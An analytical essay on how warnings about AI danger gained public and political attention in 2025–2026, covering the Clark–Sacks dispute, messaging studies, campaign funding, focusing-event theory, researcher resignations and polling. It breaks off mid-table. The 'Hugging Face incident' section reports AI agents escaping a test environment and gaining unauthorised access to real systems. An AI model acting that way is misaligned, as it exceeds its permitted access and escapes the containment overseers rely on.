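The fourth frame is about the people giving the warning. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay based on a talk he had given in Berkeley. He compared himself to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child normally turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that with AI, people find that the shapes are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about the technology but also deeply afraid of it.

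David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to supervise it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was scaring state legislators into passing laws that would burden start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei answered that SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

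Amodei answered the charge about start-ups well, but his answer could not settle the question of motive. Anthropic does gain customers from its reputation for caution, though a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Sacks had shifted the argument from whether advanced AI is dangerous to whether Clark was sincere. Clark could offer evidence about the danger but very little about his own sincerity.

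People well outside the administration have also attributed AI safety concerns to self-interest. During the Pentagon dispute, The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* quoted Jack Poulson, a journalist who had once resigned from Google in protest, as suspecting that the company's stand was meant to keep its employees welcome in liberal circles. The magazine also made the more substantial point that the military was already using Claude to help choose targets in Iran. On the left, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of superhuman machines inflates the value of the companies that make them. Boine objects that most of OpenAI's first recruits joined because they believed in its mission.

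### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that apocalyptic warnings distract people from what AI is doing now. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits.

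Headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Respondents were far more worried about present harms throughout.

That answers the complaint for individual readers, but not for newspapers and legislatures, where, as Hilgartner and Bosk argued, space is limited. An editor who runs an extinction story on the front page has to leave another story off it, and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one less day for hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi gave every participant headlines to read, so their experiments could not measure this competition for space.

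### Which warnings get people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They say warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember best what they can relate to themselves. Google search data seemed to support their argument. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported Adam Raine's suicide.

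They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last.

The two lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take the risks of AI more seriously, so they were looking for messages that work and had no reason to play down extinction. But their test made people choose between messages, so it can only rank them and can't show that even the winning message would get anybody to sign a petition or write to a legislator. The researchers' own focus groups also raised a doubt about their top theme, because participants worried about their jobs but seldom saw jobs as a political issue, and thought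 it was up to them to retrain.

Events in 2026 partly support the paper. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres during the midterm campaign, which was well under way by September. All three issues are concrete, although Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested electricity bills.

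The Pentagon feud fits less well. Domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons were also not among the six themes, and hardly any of the people who deleted ChatGPT had encountered them in their own lives. But deleting the app was easy, and people had two sides to choose between. A ranking of messages by subject doesn't account for either factor.

### The campaign groups of 2026

By 2026, donors were funding the rival frames. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one light set of national rules instead of many differing state laws, which it argued would slow American companies and help China. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups to spend on state races.

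On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favoured safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, two weeks before the Pentagon's sanctions. People who already believed that the company used fear to shape regulation could now point to the donation.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the most advanced models and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The advertisements against him focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. Bores said he had quit over the company's immigration work, and one of Leading the Future's donors was a co-founder of Palantir. Voters in the heavily Democratic district were much more likely to be angry about deportations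 than about model testing.

Public First made similar calculations. Its early advertisements supported two Republicans, praising Marsha Blackburn's record on protecting children online and Pete Ricketts's efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. The safety side was willing to use the China frame where it suited the audience. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups did worse in November, but the winning advertisements are weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety, since so few of them were about it.

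### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Both camps set up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that neither wanted AI to become one party's issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four AI measures that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

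At that point, the parties agreed on a good deal. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about particular uses. Among Democrats, 65 per cent thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. For police use, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent.

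Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who argues for it, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. Idaho illustrates the first. In 2019 a Republican legislator there proposed a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then talked about transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Bail companies, whose business the software threatened, had also campaigned for the bill.

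In Colorado two years later, a bill on insurance pricing that centred on racial discrimination passed on a straight party-line vote. The next year, several Republicans who had opposed it supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, after six academics testified in favour.

The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent. All four measures passed, so the study offers little evidence about bills that failed because of a partisan fight. Its evidence also predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues think the early agreement was partly superficial and was already fading as legislators moved from disclosure to stricter rules. Agreement in Idaho also involved a concession, since the final law did not address bias directly.

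### What a contest costs

Schattschneider thought that widening a fight did not always help the people who started it. In the chapter *The Displacement of Conflicts* (Schattschneider, 1960), he argued that a new dispute can replace an old one by dividing people along a different line, so that former allies end up on opposite sides. He wrote of "the power of irrelevance", which turns one conflict into another.

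Something like this happened to Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and weapons. People in both parties have long feared government surveillance. But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) quotes Trump attacking a "Radical Left AI company". His attack invited Republicans to treat the limits as a question of whose side they were on. On weapons, the legislators' answers in 2021 suggest that Republicans were already receptive.

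The feud between the companies also shifted attention from the original question to which chief executive was more honest. Digiday noted that the public rallied to Anthropic in the same week that the company dropped a firm pledge to pause training if it could not guarantee that a more powerful model was safe. Goldman observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had at times tested each other's models before release, and wondered how much cooperation on safety to expect from them now. Such voluntary cooperation depends on people who have just called each other liars, and it matters more while governments do little.

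Yet the contest also produced a result that quieter methods had not. PauseAI UK waited five months for Google to say when the British institute had received its model. OpenAI reopened a military contract within three days of announcing it, under pressure from customers, staff and a competitor. The two additions Altman described dealt with surveillance and the intelligence agencies, not autonomous weapons.

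## Incidents, a prepared audience and the timing of a breakthrough

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that AI companies were endangering everybody. Nobody had punished him and no rival company took his side, yet his warning probably reached more people in two days than any earlier warning by an AI researcher. Better-known researchers had left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with similar messages since 2023, but the public was less ready to listen then.

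### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland strictly defined focusing events, which can push a problem up the agenda. They are sudden and fairly rare. They do harm, or show that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at practically the same time, so the officials and lobbyists who usually manage the subject cannot decide what an event means before others hear of it.

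Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that much of the response in Congress depended on who was already organised. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with plans for making buildings safer. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and legislators talked mostly about relief. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law within 17 months.

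John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why preparation matters. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon held 247 interviews about health and transport with people in and around the US federal government. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anybody wants it. A policy window is a short period in which somebody can bring the three together, for example by attaching an old proposal to a new problem while politicians are receptive. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by elections.

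Kingdon also found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has more effect if it confirms what people already suspected, or if a similar event soon follows and the first no longer looks like a fluke. Both theories are easier to apply in hindsight. Observers usually recognise a window because a law passed during it, and hardly anyone records the windows that closed without one.

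### The hope for a warning shot

Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity hope that a smaller disaster, which they call a warning shot, will come first and convince everybody else. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes the difficulty behind this hope for people who want an immediate halt to more general AI. The harm AI has done so far is tiny compared with the harm they predict, so many others are waiting for more evidence.

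Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the greatest dangers. *Warning shots*, a post on the movement's online forum, compares the hoped-for warning shot to a medical test. The writer had ignored an unhealthy habit but dropped it almost at once when a blood test showed high levels of fat.

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, thinks it is a fantasy to hope that a disaster will be enough to bring regulation. "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone," wrote Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*. She argues that somebody has to connect the harm with the danger, because people will not do so from the event alone. She imagines deaths in which AI may have played a part. The country might respond by debating end-of-life care, and people who later heard of a similar case would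 worry less because the story was familiar.

Elmore thinks an effective warning shot has to give people "a jolt to the gut" that they understand immediately. She felt one when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. But ChatGPT had hurt nobody, and millions of people tried it without feeling such alarm. Presumably Elmore already held the beliefs that made it frightening.

Her critics accept much of this. One reader, replying to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when policymakers and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. That is close to Kingdon's idea, and it avoids wishing for a disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues for planning ahead, especially for ambiguous events, and complains that almost nobody is doing so. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much an event can do without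 preparation.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, mentions two models, while Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, mentions more than 1,200 agents. Both may be right, since many agents can run on one model. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week, and both companies paused some of their tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

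The incident meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was rare, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that worse could happen. It seemed sudden to the public only because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it on a single day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that the behaviour had developed over months and that in some cases OpenAI did not know about it for weeks. The second announcement was the kind of follow-up that Kingdon thought a crisis needs.

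Members of Congress reacted quickly. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and said in a press release that the danger of advanced models was "no longer theoretical". The same day Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill must already have existed, and few legislators can draft a serious bill from nothing in two days. Both men had also led a House task force on AI in 2024. They look like Kingdon's entrepreneurs, who have proposals ready before a problem gets attention.

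Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. Lieu's was number 9917 in the House in that Congress, and most bills never get a vote. The quick response also came from specialists, so it does not show that the subject had reached the mainstream public.

Elmore's objection holds up well here, because people broadly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what it meant. Lieu saw models that had gone "rogue" and needed an off switch. Lambert thought the agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks in ways nobody had expected, and blamed companies that were too rushed to watch their models closely. He wanted more transparency and penalties for laboratories that break the law, even by accident. Wang, writing in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, treated the incident mainly as something that effective altruists had exploited.

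The people who hoped for a warning shot also got part of what they expected. Two bills appeared in two days, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes Washington in September as still rattled by the incident. Without the incident, Coxon would have had no recent case to point to, but it did not by itself cause the alarm that followed his resignation seven weeks later.

### The employees' letter

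On 28 July employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Wang counts 1,300 signatures and Lichtenberg more than 1,100. The signatories include Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Only 13 people, some of them anonymous, had signed the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn the public. Speaking up had evidently become much easier, at least for people who did it as a group and in careful language.

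Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before, and one of Guidelight's leaders, Steven Adler, was a former OpenAI safety researcher. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race to build artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025), almost the same image that Coxon used twenty months later.

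The letter made news, but received far less coverage than the events of September. It might have been expected to get more attention than any single resignation, since it had more than a thousand signatories, some of them very senior, and came out a week after the incident. The earlier cases suggest that it didn't because a long list of names has no central character, none of the signatories had to give up anything in public, and the word "pacing" doesn't sound frightening. Many readers may also have wondered why people who wanted to slow down didn't simply do so.

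### Four resignations

The departures of four researchers make a better comparison, because each researcher left a leading company and gave roughly the same basic warning, that AI was becoming dangerous.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away, and he has since put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page letter. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he was worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry.

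Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

| | Seniority | Reach | Colleagues' response | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour | *New York Times* interview; no comparable count | Google restated its commitment to responsible AI | Washington was already taking up AI after ChatGPT |
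| Leike, May 2024 | co-leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team | 6.1 million views | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | five senators questioned OpenAI two months later |
| Sharma, February 2026 | senior safety researcher | about 1 million views in 48 hours | little public comment | none of note |
| Coxon, September 2026 | researcher, a few months at Anthropic | 142 million views in about 36 hours | safety staff agreed in public, then the chief executive | senators of both parties within two days |

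Reach did not follow seniority among the four, since the least senior drew by far the most attention. The view counts are only roughly comparable. X counts a view each time a post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can count several times, and the site may have shown posts differently in 2024. Even so, Coxon's figure is more than twenty times Leike's.

The attention also went well beyond X. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) says a friend who writes about the arts asked her, in a group chat of reporters who do not cover technology, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

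Politicians of both parties joined in, though some had already been active on AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for colleagues. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, said the country needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But President Trump has largely dismissed such worries as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

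The four warnings differ in a way that matters to newspapers, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly the same as Coxon's. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, and Sharma's letter was hard to summarise. Coxon said that AI might kill the reader, gave a date, and attributed the belief to the people building it. Tech Brew counted at least four prominent "loud" departures in the week Sharma left, and a casual reader of the news could easily have confused them. One was that of Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

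### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Nearly all of that time was at OpenAI, though some readers took his wording to mean a long career at Anthropic. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o and other models, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

Reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. That would put his first day in early May. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most, and notes that some critics say six weeks.

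His own account is the most detailed and fits the vesting rule, but no public document settles the matter. On any of these figures he was new to the company, though still well placed to describe how researchers at two laboratories talk about risk. He had little time to see how Anthropic made decisions, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in the future, which is a weaker charge than his statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

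### Why September?

Lichtenberg's explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for other reasons, above all data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When Hinton left Google, hardly anybody outside the industry had an opinion about data centres. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres quickly was a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. At least 71 per cent opposed having one near them, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict building.

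This hostility probably made people readier to believe bad things about AI companies. But people who object to higher power bills have no particular reason to fear extinction, and Axios notes that until September the backlash had mostly been about tangible harms such as bills, deepfakes and jobs. The timing also fits only loosely, because most Americans already opposed data centres by the end of March, yet no warning in the following five months, including the employees' letter, spread nearly as widely as Coxon's.

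Asked by *Wired* why his statement had broken through when so many similar ones had not, Coxon called it "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent escapes from test environments. Forlini agrees that the Hugging Face incident gave people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The incident fits the subject of the warning better than data centres do, since both the incident and the warning were about losing control. That explains why the warning sounded believable, but not the seven-week gap.

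Paddo's third answer is that senior colleagues agreed with Coxon, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Readers who suspected Coxon of exaggerating could now see current employees saying the same.

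Hubinger's reply came early enough to matter. Stanciuc (2026) quoted it the next morning, European time, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But paddo overstates the contrast with earlier cases. In 2024 Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and many senior people had signed the July letter. Hubinger's reply differed in being blunter and including a number.

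Dario Amodei's support came too late to explain the first surge. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger but differed on the remedy. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for the industry to pace itself, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A headline about their agreement left out this difference.

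The election helps explain why politicians responded so quickly, more than why the public was interested. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when serious campaigning traditionally begins in the United States, and eight weeks before the midterm vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI was already a central issue in the campaign. But the three senators quoted above, Murphy, Sanders and Cruz, had won new terms in 2024 and were not on the ballot. They may have been thinking of their parties or their own later ambitions, or they may simply have been alarmed.

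### Was it staged?

Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, which it published 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups beforehand to spread the word. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks the politicians mostly joined in after the story had begun to spread.

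Planning of this kind is normal and usually achieves much less. PauseAI UK also gave a magazine an exclusive on its letter about Gemini and got a few days of coverage. The arrangement with the *Journal* ensured that Coxon would have a respectable story in print on the first day, but it could not have guaranteed 142 million views.

A more personal criticism comes from Goertzel (2026), who has spent decades trying to build general AI. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* argues that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom who entered the industry and chose his moment to leave it. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He also cites a report that Coxon received a scholarship of $20,159 the next year from a foundation close to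 the movement, though he admits the exact figure is "online gossip at this point". Coxon has said he would like to become an independent commentator or work for an auditing body, so he had something to gain from being well known.

Many people probably imagined an engineer who became frightened by what he saw at work. If the details are right, Coxon may have been frightened before he arrived. But his post did not say that the job had changed his mind, and someone who already worried about AI could still report accurately on what his colleagues believed. Goertzel himself thinks the fear is heartfelt. Lambert, who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, also defends Coxon's sincerity and notes that established researchers who knew of his plans vouched for him.

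Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which removed the suspicion that he was promoting the company before it sold shares to the public. He still holds equity in OpenAI, where he did most of his work, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise the value of that stake unless, as some critics believe, all talk of AI's dangerous power is advertising.

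Wang makes the broadest accusation, that effective altruists used the incident, the letter and the resignation to build support for a slowdown. He traces ties between the organisations that backed the letter and the movement's funders. He also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of campaign money for both Lieu and Obernolte. American companies cannot legally give to candidates directly, so such rankings combine donations from employees and company committees.

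Many of these connections are real, and the organisations disclose some on their own websites. They show that people with shared beliefs knew and funded one another, but not that anyone planned the sequence, which began with OpenAI's own agents and a disclosure by OpenAI. Birkland and Kingdon would expect such a network behind any event that made a difference, whether or not its members were right.

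The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a different complaint, that Coxon was "vagueposting" and offered no proof anyone could act on. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company. Forlini shares some of the frustration, since Coxon named no project to stop and no law to pass. But she suggests that a warning without documents may make it easier for other employees to speak, as they will not feel they have to prove a case. The vagueness may also have helped the warning spread, because readers had no details to get lost in and the companies had no specific allegation to deny.

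### Chance and cascades

Some of the gap between Coxon and Sharma may be luck. Coxon's announcement was his first post on X, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, so he had no reputation there. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how much luck can matter. They let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs, while the researchers divided others among eight separate "worlds" in which people could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In those worlds popular songs became more popular, and the most popular songs differed from one world to the next. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to those in between.

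If we could rerun 2026 several times, Coxon's post might have drawn little attention in some versions, and Sharma's letter might have drawn a lot in others. We can't check this.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how alarm about a danger spreads. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When somebody expresses alarm, others find the danger more plausible, and when they repeat the alarm, the danger comes to mind more easily still. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and take other people's alarm as information. Others join because they want approval, or fear looking callous if they keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein called the people who start such a process on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

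Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's view count is not evidence that he was right or wrong. Kuran and Sunstein wanted officials to obtain independent expert assessments before acting on a scare. This is hard to do for advanced AI because the companies hold much of the best evidence, and their staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

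Kuran had earlier developed a related idea, preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Many people had privately despised their governments but assumed that few others did. When a few protested safely, others realized that many people shared their views, and support for the regimes collapsed within weeks. Coxon made a similar claim about AI executives, saying that they chose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". Paddo calls the replies to his post a preference cascade, a term he borrowed from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

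Preference falsification only partly fits the laboratories. Altman and Amodei had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and Amodei had been giving similar warnings to Axios for years. The staff who agreed with Coxon were hardly revealing a secret, though they had seldom put it so bluntly to such a large audience. Preference falsification may matter more among people outside the industry who had long worried about AI but thought they would sound foolish if they said so, though nobody has measured how many there were.

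The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person's readiness. Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he or she will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

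If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window and everyone else would look on, because nobody would join a single rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Reporters would describe the original crowd as a mob and the changed one as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The example suggests how a prepared audience and luck could both have mattered in the resignations. If some earlier event lowered every threshold above 0 by one in the second crowd, where only one person acted, two people would follow the first, others would follow them, and all 100 would join again. The Hugging Face incident and the anger over data centres may have lowered many people's thresholds slightly. Hubinger may have been the person with threshold 1, whose early agreement made it easier for the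 next colleague to speak.

Real people do not all watch the same crowd, and some have more influence than others, so a senior researcher's agreement can count as much as that of many strangers. Nobody knows the thresholds in advance. Sharma's letter, which faded after a couple of days in February, could have done so because few people shared his concern, or because thousands shared it and each was waiting for somebody else to go first.

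## From attention to worry, priorities and votes

Coxon's warning reached the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended twelve days after he resigned, 69 per cent of American adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Some probably overstated how closely they had followed it, as people tend to do with news, but the figure is still very high for a technology story.

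When a dispute breaks through, it may change public awareness, opinion, priority or behaviour. Awareness is whether people have heard of the dispute, and priority is how much it matters to them compared with their other concerns. Together, these two make up salience. Behaviour includes voting, writing to a legislator or deleting an app. In the American polls of 2026, one of the four often changed without the others.

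### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

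That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely and also made AI a top issue. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 6 per cent of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, or 1.6 per cent of all voters. So this group was hardly more inclined than other voters to name AI as a priority. About 7 per cent of them did, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the rest. Because the published figures are rounded, the group's true share could be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent, but even 11 per cent is low.

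Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest. Another possible explanation is that telling a pollster extinction is "likely" has no consequences, so some who say it may not believe it in the way they believe their rent will go up. Others may firmly believe it but see no candidate who would do anything about it, and name the cost of living because a vote might affect that. The "don't care" in the headline therefore overstates the data, which show only that these voters put at least two other issues first.

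### Questions that pollsters asked more than once

Pollsters can show that opinion has moved only by asking similar samples the same question in the same words at least twice. They have done this for few questions about AI.

From 4 to 8 December 2025, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44 per cent immigration and 41 per cent health care. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) also lists crime, taxes, the environment and, at only 4 per cent, women's rights, but it does not list AI.

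The best evidence of change since then is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July.

| Answer | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | −2 (not tested) |
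| Expects AI's effect on the US over ten years to be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only the last change is large enough to rule out chance. The 1,241 people who took part both times shifted by about the same amount, so the change isn't the result of interviewing different people either. Opposition rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats.

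The first survey wave began ten days before Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic, and the second ended two days before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test. Between the two waves, the Pentagon dispute and the trial between Musk and Altman were national news. Americans reported hearing no more about AI than before, and their opinion of it was no worse, but they turned sharply against data centers.

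Respondents also reported using AI less. The share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. This might be a protest, but the second wave of the survey ran into the summer holidays, when many people have less work and no homework.

Fear about jobs has risen over a longer period. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers told Gallup that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published this a week after Coxon resigned, so it probably did most of the interviews before the public had heard of him.

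### The polls of September and October

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly after Coxon's resignation. Their results, such as those on the pace of development, are easy to misread as a trend.

Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing. AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University asked people which of four possible courses for AI companies came closest to their own view. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new organisation that Alex Bores founded after losing his race for Congress.

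| Poll | September 2026 | Sample | Share on the side of slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Bores's organisation | by the 16th | 1,502 registered voters | half: AI is moving too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17th to 20th | 1,277 adults | 55%: a slowdown would be good |
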